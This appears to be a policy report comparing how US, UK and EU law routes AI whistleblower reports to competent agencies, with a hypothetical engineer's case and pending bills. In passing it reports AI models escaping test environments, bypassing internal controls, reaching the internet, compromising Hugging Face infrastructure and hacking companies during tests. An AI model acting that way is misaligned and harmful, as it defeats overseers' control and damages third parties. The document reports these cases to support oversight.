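# Routing AI whistleblower reports across multiple government agencies

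## Why one AI report can concern several agencies

A whistleblower report is information about wrongdoing or danger that a worker gives to someone able to act on it. Governments usually divide the power to act by subject. One agency polices what companies tell investors, another what they tell customers, and another how they handle personal data. A few governments now also have an office that supervises the most capable AI models. A warning from inside an AI company often involves several of these subjects, because one failed safety test can matter to investors, customers and the wider public. The worker has to pick an office to tell, and that office has to decide what to do about the parts of the report it has no power to act on.

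A recipient is a person or body to whom a worker can make a report with legal protection. The competent authority is the body with legal power to investigate or correct the matter. They are often the same body, but sometimes the recipient lacks power over all or part of the report's subject. It can then make a referral, transferring the report or the relevant part to another agency. Or it can use signposting, which means only telling the worker which body to approach. The worker then has to make a new report for the competent authority to learn of the matter.

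### Reports and retaliation complaints

Some employers punish workers for making reports. A worker who seeks a remedy for this makes a separate claim, called a retaliation complaint, which usually goes to a different office from the report. According to LawAI's *How to design AI whistleblower legislation*, a guide for US lawmakers, the worker typically sues the employer or files a complaint with a government agency, asking for money or the old job back.

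The Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which Congress passed in 2002 after the Enron accounting scandal, sends reports of fraud and complaints of retaliation to different agencies. An employee who suspects fraud against shareholders can tell the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which enforces the securities laws. If the company then fires the employee, the retaliation complaint goes to the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), part of the Department of Labor. The employee has 180 days to file, and OSHA can order the company to reinstate the employee with back pay. Under OSHA's *Investigator's Desk Aid to the Sarbanes-Oxley Act (SOX) Whistleblower Protection Provision* (2018), investigators decide whether the Act covers the company, whether the employee did something the Act protects, and whether there is reasonable cause to believe the company retaliated. They do not have to decide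 whether the fraud took place, because the Act protects a reasonable belief even if it turns out to be mistaken. An engineer fired over a report about an AI model could therefore win the job back without any agency having examined the model, and a regulator could act against the company while the engineer remains out of work.

The work is divided for practical reasons. An investigator judging a dismissal needs to find out what the managers knew, when they knew it and how they treated other staff, while an agency judging a model needs people who understand models.

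In the United Kingdom, a whistleblower sends the report to a regulator and the retaliation complaint to an employment tribunal, a court for workplace disputes. Press coverage can confuse the two. Hodge (2026), in *UK experts divided over sudden rise in whistleblower reports*, described a "massive rise" in reports, but these came from workers bringing claims at tribunals, and a count of those claims cannot show how many warnings reached a regulator.

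### What the choice of recipient settles

By choosing a recipient, the worker settles whether the law offers protection and whether anyone can act. One does not guarantee the other.

Paul Somers, a vice president at the property company Digital Realty Trust, told senior management about suspected violations of securities law. According to the ABA Journal, Somers said the company fired him shortly afterwards, in 2014. In 2018 the US Supreme Court ruled 9–0 that the retaliation ban in the Dodd-Frank Act, the 2010 financial reform law, covers only people who have reported to the SEC, according to SCOTUSblog's *Digital Realty Trust, Inc. v. Somers*. Sarbanes-Oxley does protect reports to a supervisor, so the same internal report can be protected under one statute and not the other.

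A protected report can also go to an agency that cannot act on it. Sarbanes-Oxley covers information given to "a federal regulatory or law enforcement agency", without specifying which. On that wording, an engineer who took evidence of securities fraud to an agency with no securities powers would still be protected, and the SEC might never hear of it.

The opposite problem arises when an office can review a report but the law does not protect the person who sent it. Pingen's (2026) *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool* reports that the European Commission opened a secure channel for AI insiders at the end of November 2025. Legal protection for people who used it was due to start only in August 2026, according to Digital Watch's *EU unveils AI whistleblower tool*. In Britain, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates financial firms and markets, may review information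 that does not meet the statutory criteria for protection, according to its *Prescribed Persons Annual Report 2025/26*.

### A worked case

In a hypothetical case, an engineer works for an AI developer that does business in the United States, the United Kingdom and the European Union. During safety tests, the engineer learns that a new model can leave its test environment, the closed set of computers that should contain it. Managers have told investors and customers that the model cannot do this. The engineer also finds that one escape, through a weakness in the company's network, exposed customers' personal data. After the engineer reports all of this to a government agency, the company fires the engineer.

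According to the Reuters journalists Merken and Scarcella (2026) in *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?*, OpenAI said in July 2026 that rogue AI agents had bypassed its internal controls, reached the open internet and compromised the infrastructure of Hugging Face, an AI startup. They add that Anthropic has reported some of its Claude models hacking into three companies' systems during cybersecurity tests.

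The table divides the invented case by subject and lists the main body with power over each part. For the UK, it lists the body that workers can approach with legal protection.

| Part of the case | United States | United Kingdom | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model safety: the model can leave its test environment | **No clear federal owner**; state laws in California and, from January 2027, New York | **No clear owner** | AI Office |
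| Securities: managers misled investors | SEC | FCA; Serious Fraud Office for serious or complex fraud | National securities regulator |
| Consumer protection: managers misled customers | Federal Trade Commission | Competition and Markets Authority | National consumer authority |
| Data protection: customers' data lay exposed | **No single federal owner**; mostly state authorities | Information Commissioner | National data protection authority |
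| Computer security: the network had a weakness | Justice Department for crimes; **otherwise no clear owner** | **No clear owner** | AI Office for the most advanced general-purpose models; otherwise national authorities |
| Employment: the company dismissed the engineer | OSHA if the company must file with the SEC; otherwise mostly state law | Employment tribunal | National courts |

The largest gap in US law is model safety. Merken and Scarcella explain that Congress has passed no law aimed specifically at the developers of highly capable AI, and that developers have no broad duty to disclose dangerous model behavior that has not yet caused concrete harm. Agencies can more easily act on related conduct. SEC rules require public companies to disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of determining that it is material to investors. The Federal Trade Commission can pursue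 a company that conceals known weaknesses or makes inaccurate claims about its safeguards. If a model's escape amounted to a crime, the Justice Department could argue that the company recklessly or knowingly allowed it. All 50 states have breach-notification laws for personal data, but there is no comprehensive federal one.

Some states have begun to fill the gap in model safety at the top of the table. California requires AI companies with revenue above $500 million to publish how they judge whether their technology could escape human control, Merken and Scarcella report. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act (RAISE Act), which takes effect on January 1, 2027, gives two state bodies a role in model safety. The attorney general can sue companies that do not comply. A new office in the Department of Financial Services can write rules, according to the legal alert *New York Finalizes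 RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), and must set up a way for developers and the public to report critical safety incidents, as the insurance publisher IRMI notes.

New York's attorney general, Letitia James, has invited AI workers to use her office's whistleblower portal, anonymously if they wish. The news report *New York urges AI workers to report unsafe or illegal development practices* (2026) lists the office's powers over data security, privacy, fraud and hacking, and its coming role under the RAISE Act. Those powers would cover much of the engineer's case, but only in New York.

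Federal agencies and courts may be unable to hear even the complaint about the dismissal. Sarbanes-Oxley mainly covers companies with publicly traded securities and others that must file reports with the SEC, along with their subsidiaries and contractors. An engineer at a privately held developer may have to rely on state laws. Many of those laws help only if the reported conduct broke some other law, as the whistleblower lawyers Alexis Ronickher and Isabel Rothberg point out in Bloomberg Government's *AI Needs Whistleblowers to Expose Problems as Technology Grows* (2026).

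Except for the tribunal, the UK entries come from an official list of prescribed persons, the bodies ministers have named to receive reports on stated subjects. Under the government's guidance, *Whistleblowing*, workers must make sure they have chosen the correct body for their issue. The choice is easy for data protection law, which goes to the Information Commissioner, and for possible breaches of consumer law, which go to the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA). For the misleading statements to investors, the engineer has to choose between the FCA, the Serious Fraud Office and the Secretary of State for Business and Trade, whose entry covers fraud and other misconduct in relation to companies.

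The version of the list dated November 26, 2025 had no entry for AI or model safety. The nearest fit was probably the Health and Safety Executive, whose remit includes risks to the public from people's activities at work, but a whistleblower would have to argue that an escaping model fell within that remit. The list also had little on computer security. Its "Cyber" heading contained only two energy bodies, and the National Crime Agency's entry covered bribery, terrorism law and money laundering but not computer misuse. The update history of *Whistleblowing* shows that the government added recipients and changed some remits on June 2, 2026, so these gaps may have narrowed.

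The European Union assigns responsibility for model safety most clearly. The European Commission's AI Office enforces the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models, which can perform many different tasks. The European Commission's *AI Act Whistleblower Tool* accepts reports from people with a professional connection to the providers of those models. According to the European Commission, providers of the most advanced models must assess and mitigate systemic risks, report serious incidents and maintain adequate cybersecurity. If the engineer's model is one of these, and the duties apply while it is still in testing, the AI Office has power over two parts of the case. Outside the AI Act, power generally lies with the member states' regulators and courts, so the table lists only a type of body, and the engineer would still have to find the right one in the right country.

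### Dangers that break no law

An agency's powers come from the laws it enforces, so a danger that breaks no law may fall outside every agency's powers. This is one form of jurisdiction gap, meaning a subject that no agency has power over or that each agency leaves to another.

In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed an open letter calling for a "right to warn". They wrote that ordinary whistleblower protections were insufficient because many of the risks that concerned them "are not yet regulated". Bullock and Arnold (2025) give an example in *Protecting AI Whistleblowers*. A company's own tests show that its new model can plan and carry out devastating cyberattacks after some manipulation of its safeguards. The company adds protections that its staff think are easy to get around, and misstates the test results in public. An enterprising prosecutor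 might find a workable charge after a disaster, but until one happens, Bullock and Arnold consider it highly uncertain that the company has broken the law, and they doubt that an employee fired for telling a government agency would have any legal recourse.

The engineer's case looks stronger than that mainly because the managers made claims about the test environment and the escape exposed personal data. Without those facts, the model would be just as able to escape. But Merken and Scarcella write that a company that finds alarming behavior in testing may have no clear obligation to disclose it publicly if there is no data breach, investor impact, consumer harm or sector-specific rule. The engineer would then have a serious warning that no federal agency had clear power to take up. In the European Union, the same facts could amount to a breach of the duty to mitigate systemic risks, which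 the AI Office can enforce.

Whistleblower protection has a similar gap. California's general whistleblower statute, which LawAI considers the most important existing protection for employees of leading AI companies, covers only reports of legal violations. A newer California law, SB 53, also protects warnings about danger, but only if the risk is "catastrophic", meaning more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026) write in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* that most state laws protect only reports of violations, and they name New York as the exception. Illinois seems to be another, since LawAI describes its statute as covering reports of a "substantial and specific danger" to employees or to public health or safety. The proposed federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act would apply a similar standard to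 AI workers nationwide.

Federal law gives immunity to a worker who discloses a trade secret to an official in confidence, but only for the purpose of reporting or investigating a suspected violation of law. An engineer who believes that a model is dangerous but lawful cannot count on that immunity. But LawAI warns that overly broad protection for disclosures could let a company obtain a competitor's secrets by hiring its staff, or help hostile actors reproduce dangerous capabilities. It suggests protecting a wide range of warnings but, where secrecy is a concern, only when they go to a designated office that can handle them securely.

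### Four designs

Governments and reformers have four main designs for getting a report to a body that can act on it. The United Kingdom publishes a list of recipients and the subjects each one handles, and leaves the worker to choose the right one. US federal proposals would generally protect a worker who reports to any agency, even if it is the wrong one. The European Union has a no-wrong-door rule: any authority that receives a report outside its remit must send it to the competent authority. The fourth design is a single intake office that receives reports on many subjects and assigns each to a competent authority.

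## A published list of recipients: the UK model

Great Britain has had an official list of recipients, called prescribed persons, since 1999. Each entry sets out the subjects that the recipient covers. Northern Ireland has separate rules. In 1998, Parliament passed the Public Interest Disclosure Act, which added whistleblower protection to the Employment Rights Act 1996. Several disasters, including the Clapham rail crash and the fire on the Piper Alpha oil platform, had shown that staff feared raising safety concerns, according to *UK whistleblowing law is stuck in 1998* (2025), a letter from the whistleblowing charity Protect.

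### The case for naming recipients

The main argument for a list is expertise. A regulator that already supervises an industry knows what normal practice looks like, which documents to ask for and what the law allows it to do next. A list also gives workers some legal certainty, because they can read a body's entry before disclosing anything. And it keeps confidential material within a limited set of offices, which is relevant to LawAI's concern that overly broad protection could expose trade secrets or dangerous AI capabilities.

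A body that knows it will receive reports can prepare for them. The Security Industry Authority (SIA), which regulates private security firms and guards, joined the list on June 2, 2026. It published guidance for whistleblowers and redesigned its online form to collect information that investigators can use (*Greater protection for whistleblowing to the SIA now in place*, 2026). David Ward, founder of the City Security Council, an industry group, said that before the listing, security workers had lacked a trusted, protected route to their regulator.

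Most listed bodies must also publish each year how many whistleblower reports they receive and how many they decide to act on. Outsiders can then see whether a body acts on its reports, at least for the subjects in its entry.

### The tests in section 43F

Section 43F of the Employment Rights Act protects reports to prescribed persons. The list itself is in *The Public Interest Disclosure (Prescribed Persons) Order 2014* (2014), which has one column for the bodies and another for their subjects. For a report to qualify, a worker has to meet four conditions:

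1. The worker reasonably believes that the information shows a recognized type of wrongdoing, which has happened, is happening or is likely to happen. The types include crimes, breaches of legal obligations, dangers to health and safety, damage to the environment, and deliberate concealment of any of these.
2. The worker reasonably believes that the report is in the public interest.
3. The recipient is on the list, and the worker reasonably believes that the matter falls within the subjects in its entry.
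4. The worker reasonably believes that the information, and any allegation in it, is substantially true.

British law can protect a worker who reports a danger to health and safety even if the employer has broken no law. It can therefore cover a report about a lawful but dangerous AI model, which many US state statutes would not. The worker still needs a recipient whose entry on the list covers the danger.

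Reporting to the employer is easier because the worker has to meet only the first two conditions and does not have to match the matter to a recipient's remit. The law firm Kingsley Napley notes that a report to an outside hotline counts as a report to the employer if the employer's whistleblowing policy authorizes it.

Telling anyone else, such as a journalist or a government office that is not on the list, is harder. The worker must reasonably believe that the information is substantially true, must not be acting for personal gain, and must be acting reasonably in the circumstances. The government's *Whistleblowing* guidance for prescribed persons, published in April 2026, adds that at least one of these must also apply:

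- The worker reasonably expects retaliation for telling the employer or a prescribed person.
- No prescribed person exists for the matter, and the worker reasonably believes that telling the employer would lead to the destruction or concealment of evidence.
- The worker has already given substantially the same information to the employer or a prescribed person.
- The failure is exceptionally serious. The law does not define this, so a tribunal decides case by case.

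### Choosing the wrong body

A worker can misjudge a listed body's remit and still have protection, because section 43F requires only a reasonable belief about that remit. A worker who reported a complex investor fraud to the Financial Conduct Authority when it belonged with the Serious Fraud Office would have a good argument that the mistake was reasonable, but one who reported it to the Food Standards Agency would not. The government's instruction to choose the correct body may make a careless choice harder to defend.

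A worker's reasonable belief that a body is on the list does not count if the body is not listed. A worker who reports to an unlisted office has to meet the stricter test for wider disclosure, even if that office understands the subject better than anyone. Having told the employer first helps, because that earlier report has its own protection and also satisfies one of the alternative conditions for wider disclosure.

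A list therefore gives workers only limited legal certainty. A worker can check in advance that a body is on the list, but only an employment tribunal can finally decide whether the report qualified for protection, and by then the employer may already have dismissed the worker.

### How ministers change the list

Ministers can amend the list by order, without a new Act of Parliament. On November 21, 2023, a minister in the technology department signed *The Public Interest Disclosure (Prescribed Persons) (Amendment) Order 2023* (2023), which added one line, "the regulation of regulated services under the Online Safety Act 2023", to the entry for Ofcom, the communications regulator. Parliament had passed that Act the month before. The order took effect on December 27. Ofcom's entry had already covered video-sharing platforms, and workers could now also report to it, with protection, about search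 engines, pornography sites and many services on which users share content.

The 2026 changes took about as long. The minister signed UK Parliament's *Public Interest Disclosure (Prescribed Persons) (Amendment) Order 2026* (2026) on April 28, and it took effect on June 2. Such orders need no vote unless someone in Parliament objects, and the time for objections ran until July 1.

Ministers made ten such orders between 2015 and 2025, though none in 2020, 2021 or 2024. Some made large changes. The 2022 order added seven recipients, changed the subjects of six and removed one, according to the Department for Business, Energy and Industrial Strategy's *Explanatory Memorandum to the Public Interest Disclosure (Prescribed Persons) (Amendment) Order 2022* (2022).

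Amendments to the list often follow laws that give a body new work, as happened with Ofcom. The SIA expects its entry to grow in the same way in spring 2027, when Martyn's Law, on protecting public venues from terrorism, takes effect. No single regulator has new powers over AI models that could prompt a similar amendment, and Coventry University's *AI Whistleblowers* (2026) describes the relevant UK legislation as fragmented.

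The public version of the list can also lag behind the law. *The Public Interest Disclosure (Prescribed Persons) (Amendment) Order 2025* made the Treasury a recipient for reports about financial sanctions from June 26, 2025. The update history of *Whistleblowing*, the government's web page for the list, records the Treasury's addition on July 30. For nearly five weeks, a worker who relied on the web page could have missed that the Treasury was the right recipient for these reports.

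### Which bodies can receive AI reports

Many bodies on the list can receive reports about AI when it involves a subject they already cover. The table pairs some of their entries with hypothetical examples.

| Recipient | Subject in its entry | AI matter it might cover |
|---|---|---|
| Information Commissioner | Data protection law | A developer trains a model on personal data unlawfully |
| Competition and Markets Authority | Sales and services that harm consumers; competition, including in digital markets | A developer misleads customers about a model's safety |
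| Ofcom | Services under the Online Safety Act | An AI search service shows users illegal content |
| Equality and Human Rights Commission | Equality and human rights law | A hiring system discriminates against women |
| Health Secretary | Public health, including the work of the medicines and medical devices regulator | Diagnostic software misses signs of disease |
| Transport Secretary | Vehicle standards, systems and components | Self-driving software fails a safety test |
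| Health and Safety Executive; local authorities | Risks to workers and the public from activities at work | A model puts people in physical danger |

As amended up to 2025, the Order did not include the AI Security Institute, the government body that tests advanced AI models. It also did not include the technology secretary or any other body responsible for the safety of the most capable models. The June 2026 update added the SIA and other recipients, but the government did not name the others in its note on the update, so it is unclear whether they included an AI body.

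The closest existing category is health and safety, which the Order divides between the Health and Safety Executive and local authorities, depending on which enforces the law for the work in question. An engineer worried about a model might therefore have to find out whether the national regulator or the local council is responsible for the developer's offices. Neither is obviously qualified to judge whether a model can escape its test environment.

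Workers can avoid having to choose among recipients by reporting to a member of the House of Commons (MP). An MP can receive a report on "any matter specified" in the list's column of subjects, so a worker whose case spans several entries can take all of it to one person. But the MP's entry adds no new subjects, so if no other entry covers model safety, the MP's doesn't either. An MP can raise a case with ministers or regulators but cannot carry out a regulator's investigation.

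### Reports outside a body's remit

A prescribed person has no general duty under section 43F or the Order to forward a report that falls outside its remit. The April 2026 guidance advises these bodies, as a general rule, to take any concern about wrongdoing seriously and take steps to address it. It lists referral to another body as an example of "further action" that they can count in their yearly reports, but it does not require a referral, set a deadline for one or tell bodies to direct the worker elsewhere. A regulator might choose to do any of this, but the worker cannot insist on it.

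The yearly reports do little to show how often workers send warnings to the wrong body, because each body's total covers only warnings within its remit. If a worker sends a warning about a model to a regulator with no power over models, the regulator need not include it in its total, whether it forwards the warning or files it away.

A published list works well for a worker whose problem matches one entry. The main weakness of the British design is that all other workers must decide for themselves where to report, although they are probably the people who know least about how government divides its work.

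### Proposals for reform

On July 14, 2025, the government published *Understanding the effectiveness of the whistleblowing framework in Great Britain*, a review of the 1998 Act and later changes, including the duty to publish yearly reports. Its *Appendices A to K* include a suggestion to create more prescribed persons for particular sectors, which is the most direct route to an AI recipient. The law firm BDBF's *Government publishes outcome of whistleblowing law review highlighting areas for future reform* lists further suggestions for a central whistleblowing body, better guidance for prescribed persons, and more frequent communication between them. Either of the last two could help with referrals even if the list stayed the same.

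Campaigners for a central body can point to the Office of the Whistleblower Bill. In *Proposed changes to the whistleblowing regime*, the barrister Cheng (2025) recounts that the House of Lords first debated such a bill in January 2020 and that an MP introduced one in the Commons in December 2024. The 2024 bill would create an independent office to protect whistleblowers and whistleblowing. The MP introduced it under the Ten Minute Rule, which allows a backbencher a short speech to introduce a bill. Such bills seldom become law without government support.

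The case for the office rests largely on the faults of the present law. Cheng criticizes the law for its high and complicated threshold for success, its arduous tribunal process, its narrow focus on work-related loss and its reactive approach. Protect argues that the 1998 legislation has failed to prevent repeated scandals in which employers ignored, sidelined or punished insiders. But most of Cheng's criticisms concern the retaliation complaint, and Parliament could fix the tribunal process without changing who receives a warning. The criticism that the law is reactive is relevant to routing, because the law offers a remedy once an employer has punished someone but gives no one the job of making sure the original warning reached a body able to act.

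A supporter of the list could reply that a new office would still depend on specialist regulators to investigate, and would add a step between them and the worker. If the list lacks a subject, ministers can add it in about five weeks. That reply is persuasive for subjects that already have a regulator, but weaker for a case that falls under several entries, because adding names to the list does not help the recipients coordinate.

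On October 12, 2026, the government opened its *Whistleblowing* consultation on how the framework operates and options for reform. Its summary contains one specific proposal, a Serious Fraud Office scheme to pay people who report economic crime. The consultation closes on January 8, 2027, so any resulting wider reform is still some way off.

For AI, Coventry University's article presents the European Commission's reporting tool as an example for the United Kingdom, but does not propose a British recipient. The AI Security Institute would be a natural candidate, because its staff test advanced models and could judge a technical warning. Listing it would also let AI workers report to it without meeting the stricter test for wider disclosure, as security workers could with the SIA once it joined the list.

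The difficulty is that the institute does research and testing and does not enforce rules against developers. A worker who reported to it would be protected and heard by experts, but another body would still need the power to make the company act. Developers might also become warier of giving the institute access to their models if it collected complaints from their employees. The list already includes others without enforcement power, such as MPs and the NSPCC, a children's charity. Even so, listing the institute would probably achieve much more if ministers also required it to refer reports and gave a regulator power over model safety.

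### Routing the engineer's report

Suppose the engineer in the worked case is employed in Britain. The Information Commissioner is still the easy choice for the exposed data, and the Competition and Markets Authority is still the easy choice for the misled customers. The report to the Commissioner can also cover the weakness in the company's network, at least where it put personal data at risk.

The right recipient for a report about the claims to investors depends on the kind of company. The FCA's entry covers companies subject to its listing rules, so it would suit a report about a developer with shares on the London market. For a privately held developer, the Business Secretary's entry on company fraud and misconduct looks safer. An engineer who chose the wrong one would probably keep legal protection but could lose time.

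The model's ability to leave its test environment is the hardest concern to match to a recipient. The engineer could report it to the Health and Safety Executive, the local council or an MP, but would need a reasonable belief that the model was likely to endanger someone's health or safety. If the AI Security Institute is still not on the list, a report to it has to pass the test for wider disclosure. The engineer's best preparation would be to tell the employer first and keep a record of it.

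The engineer therefore has to send at least four reports, based on much the same evidence, to bodies that have no general duty to pass them to one another. Sending the whole file to the Information Commissioner would be simpler but riskier. The engineer could hardly claim a reasonable belief that the Commissioner deals with investor fraud, and the company might tell a tribunal that it dismissed the engineer over that part of the file. Even if the Commissioner investigated the exposed data thoroughly, the other bodies might not learn that the model can escape.

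## Protecting a report to any agency: the US federal proposals

The leading US proposal would let the engineer send the whole file to one regulator without matching each part to the right agency. On May 15, 2025, Senator Chuck Grassley and five colleagues from both parties introduced the U.S. Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025), or S. 1792. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Ted Lieu introduced a companion bill the same day, the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025), or H.R. 3460. Both bills would protect reports to regulators and law enforcement agencies in general.

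### The case for a broad clause

An engineer may know exactly how a model got out of its test environment but not which agency handles such incidents. Lawyers would struggle too, since no federal agency is clearly responsible for model safety. A broad recipient clause lets the worker report without first finding the right agency. In Britain, an employer can dispute whether the worker's choice of body was reasonable, whereas under S. 1792 the agency's remit would hardly come up.

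A broad clause also protects workers who try elsewhere after one agency ignores their report. If SEC staff set a report aside, the worker can take the same evidence to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the Justice Department or a senator, and be protected each time. The worker can also write to all of them on the same day.

Such a clause doesn't need updating. S. 1792 would cover a new AI regulator from the day Congress created it, whereas British ministers have to amend their list whenever a regulator gains new work.

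Sayidali and colleagues imagine an OpenAI employee who, before the company's model broke out and reached Hugging Face's systems, realized it could do so and told a government body. They consider it unclear whether current law would protect that employee. A law that protected only reports to the competent authority might not help either, because there may have been no such authority before the escape.

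### What the clause covers

S. 1792 protects a worker who gives information to any of the following:

- "the appropriate regulatory official or the Attorney General"
- "a regulatory or law enforcement agency"
- "any Member of Congress or any committee of Congress"

A separate paragraph protects reports inside the company, to a supervisor or to someone with authority to deal with the problem.

Under the bill, the worker needs a reasonable belief about the conduct but not about the recipient's powers. Read literally, it would protect an engineer who reported an escaping AI model to the Federal Maritime Commission, which regulates ocean shipping.

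An employer might object that the first item refers to the "appropriate" official, and that this word would have no effect if a report to any agency were protected. Courts prefer to read a statute so that every word has some effect. The worker could answer that the second item has no such limit. The bill uses "appropriate" again where it protects people who assist an agency's investigation, which suggests that the drafters left it out of the second item on purpose.

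The word "regulatory" may cause more trouble. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department office that tests advanced models, belongs to the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a non-regulatory agency. An engineer who took a warning to CAISI might have to argue that it counts as part of a regulatory agency because other parts of the Commerce Department regulate exports. It is also unclear whether the White House's SI Force, a task force on AI, would count, even though it has set developers a deadline of December 31, 2026 to hire outside safety auditors. The clause therefore covers nearly every agency with enforcement powers, but may not cover the agencies that know most about AI.

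It is also unclear whether the clause covers state bodies. In *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, a supportive critique of the bill, Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026) recommend adding state regulators and attorneys general by name.

The bill covers reports about violations of federal law connected with AI, security lapses that could let someone steal or otherwise acquire a state-of-the-art system, and any "failure to appropriately respond" to a substantial and specific danger. Gitau and colleagues want to delete the quoted words. They argue that a worker would have to show both that the danger existed and that the company responded inadequately, and that an employer could cite any response, however cosmetic, as a defense.

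Those words could also affect where a worker reports first. A worker who goes to an agency before managers have had time to react may find it harder to show that the managers failed to respond. Telling the company first would be more cautious, though the bill does not require it.

Another limit is that the bill protects only a "lawful act", so it might not help someone who gave classified material to officials without clearance to see it. Trade secrets pose a less extreme problem. The federal immunity for disclosing them does not cover reports of dangers that break no law, so an employer could argue that an engineer who revealed trade secrets to report such a danger had not acted lawfully.

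### No duty on the recipient

S. 1792 imposes duties on employers and sets a procedure for retaliation complaints, which go to the Department of Labor. It imposes no duties on the recipient of a whistleblower report, so an agency could refuse the report, or accept it and take no action. If the subject were outside the agency's remit, it would not have to refer the report, share it with an agency that could use it, or tell the worker where to go instead.

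S. 1792 also does not require agencies to publish yearly figures on the reports they receive, as most UK prescribed persons must, so Congress would have no regular way to learn how many AI reports had reached agencies that could not act on them.

The bill's friendly critics mostly want to widen the set of people who may hear a report. Gitau and colleagues propose about a dozen amendments, and none would make an agency accept or refer one. Their main proposal on reporting channels is to protect a worker who goes public in any of these situations:

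- The worker has already reported inside or outside the company, and no adequate action has followed within a reasonable time.
- The worker reasonably believes there is an imminent and serious danger to public safety or health.
- The worker reasonably believes that using those channels would be futile, or would lead to retaliation or the concealment of evidence.

Public disclosure on these terms would give agencies a reason to take reports seriously, since a neglected report might reach the press. But the details that prove an AI model is dangerous may also help someone misuse it.

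### The 2026 defense-bill amendment

Congress passes a defense authorization bill almost every year, and senators often try to attach other measures to it. Grassley and Senator Chris Coons did so on June 24, 2026, when they filed amendment SA 6115 to S. 4784, the Senate's defense bill for fiscal 2027. According to the Congressional Record (2026), the amendment "was ordered to lie on the table", which for a newly filed amendment means only that the text is available for a later vote, not that it was defeated. Senators filed more than 200 amendments to the same bill that day.

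Sayidali and colleagues wrote in August that the amendment's protections were nearly identical to those of S. 1792, and that the amendment gave the proposal its best chance of reaching a vote. By then the House had passed its own defense bill by 216 votes to 212 (Williams, 2026, *House narrowly passes $1.15 trillion defense bill*). For SA 6115 to become law, its text would have to survive negotiations between the two chambers. It is unclear whether the Senate ever voted on it.

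The original bill, S. 1792, was still in a Senate committee in July 2026, according to PolicySoup's legislative tracker, *S. 1792 (119th) Congressional Activities*. This Congress ends on January 3, 2027, and sponsors will have to reintroduce any bill that has not passed by then.

### Other federal bills

The U.S. House of Representatives' *The Great American AI Act Discussion Draft* (2026), dated June 2, copies the recipient list of S. 1792 almost word for word. It lets workers report less than S. 1792 does, because its definition of an "AI violation" covers only breaches of federal law. A cross-reference to the whistleblower law for federal employees may extend protection to reports of dangers, since that law covers a "substantial and specific danger". An engineer who warned about a lawful but dangerous model would need a court to read the cross-reference broadly. The U.S. House of Representatives'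 *Section-by-Section Summary Great American Artificial Intelligence Act (Discussion Draft)* mentions only reports of violations.

The draft has much more precise rules for information from companies and auditors than for reports from workers. A developer would have to report a critical safety incident to CAISI within 15 days, or within 24 hours if it posed an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Large developers would also have to hire licensed private auditors. If an auditor decided that a developer's failure to comply with the auditing rules posed an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have seven days to refer the matter to the US Attorney General. State attorneys general could opt in to receive both kinds of information. A worker's report of the same incident to an agency would not trigger any of these steps.

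The auditors are not on the list of recipients, though developers would have to give them access to staff. An engineer who answered an auditor's questions frankly might have to claim protection under the paragraph on internal reports, by arguing that the auditor was "working for the employer". That argument would be awkward because the auditor's license depends on independence.

Three other proposals, the FRONTIER, MONITOR and SAFE AI bills, would each set up a regulator in the Commerce Department with power to block dangerous models. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the bills on testing and enforcement, but not on who may receive a worker's report. The new regulator would fill the federal gap in model safety, and if Congress also passed S. 1792, a report to that regulator would clearly fall within the recipient clause.

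| Proposal | What it would change for an AI report | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AI Whistleblower Protection Act | Protects reports to regulators, law enforcement, the Attorney General and Congress | Introduced May 2025; in Senate committee as of July 2026 |
| SA 6115 | Nearly identical protections | Filed June 24, 2026; outcome unclear |
| Great American AI Act | Nearly the same recipients; company incident reports go to CAISI | Published as a discussion draft in June 2026 |
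| FRONTIER Act | New regulator and outside auditors, but no binding federal safety standards | Revised by Representative Lori Trahan; not law |
| MONITOR Act | New regulator must approve advanced models before release | Proposed by Senator Adam Schiff; not law |
| SAFE AI Act | Government evaluators work inside AI companies | Discussion draft with one Republican backer |

The FRONTIER Act began as H.R. 9925, a bipartisan bill that Obernolte and Representative Scott Franklin proposed on July 23, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). Obernolte has not formally joined Trahan's revised version, though Hashim and colleagues report that he and Trahan are still talking.

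The SAFE AI Act would probably make the most difference for workers because they could raise concerns with a government evaluator in the same building. An evaluator with a regulator's powers would fit the phrase "appropriate regulatory official" well. But most of the act's measures would not start for 18 months.

### How awards steer reports

Even if the law protects reports to any agency, only some agencies pay for them. The SEC pays whistleblowers 10 to 30 percent of what it collects in cases with penalties above $1 million. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) has a similar program for futures and other derivatives markets, and the Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN) has one for money laundering and sanctions violations. The Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, which senators proposed in 2025, would create another at the Commerce Department for reports of export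 control violations.

These programs reward information about violations of the laws each agency enforces. A worker who knows that a model is dangerous and that managers lied about it to investors could receive an SEC award only for reporting the lie. The worker, and any lawyer working for a share of the award, therefore has a reason to focus the report on the lie and treat the danger as background. S. 1792 offers no award, so it would leave this incentive in place.

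The Dodd-Frank Act adds another reason to choose the SEC. Since the Somers ruling, the act's ban on retaliation has covered only people who have reported to the SEC. Under the SEC's rules, a worker who reports to another federal agency or Congress first can keep that earlier date for an award claim by sending the SEC the same information within 120 days.

In 2024, OpenAI insiders alleged in a complaint to the SEC that the company's agreements required employees to get its consent before disclosing confidential information to federal authorities, and to give up their right to whistleblower awards. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left OpenAI that year, risked nearly $2 million in vested equity by refusing to sign a lifelong promise not to criticize the company, according to Sayidali and colleagues. OpenAI backed down after press coverage.

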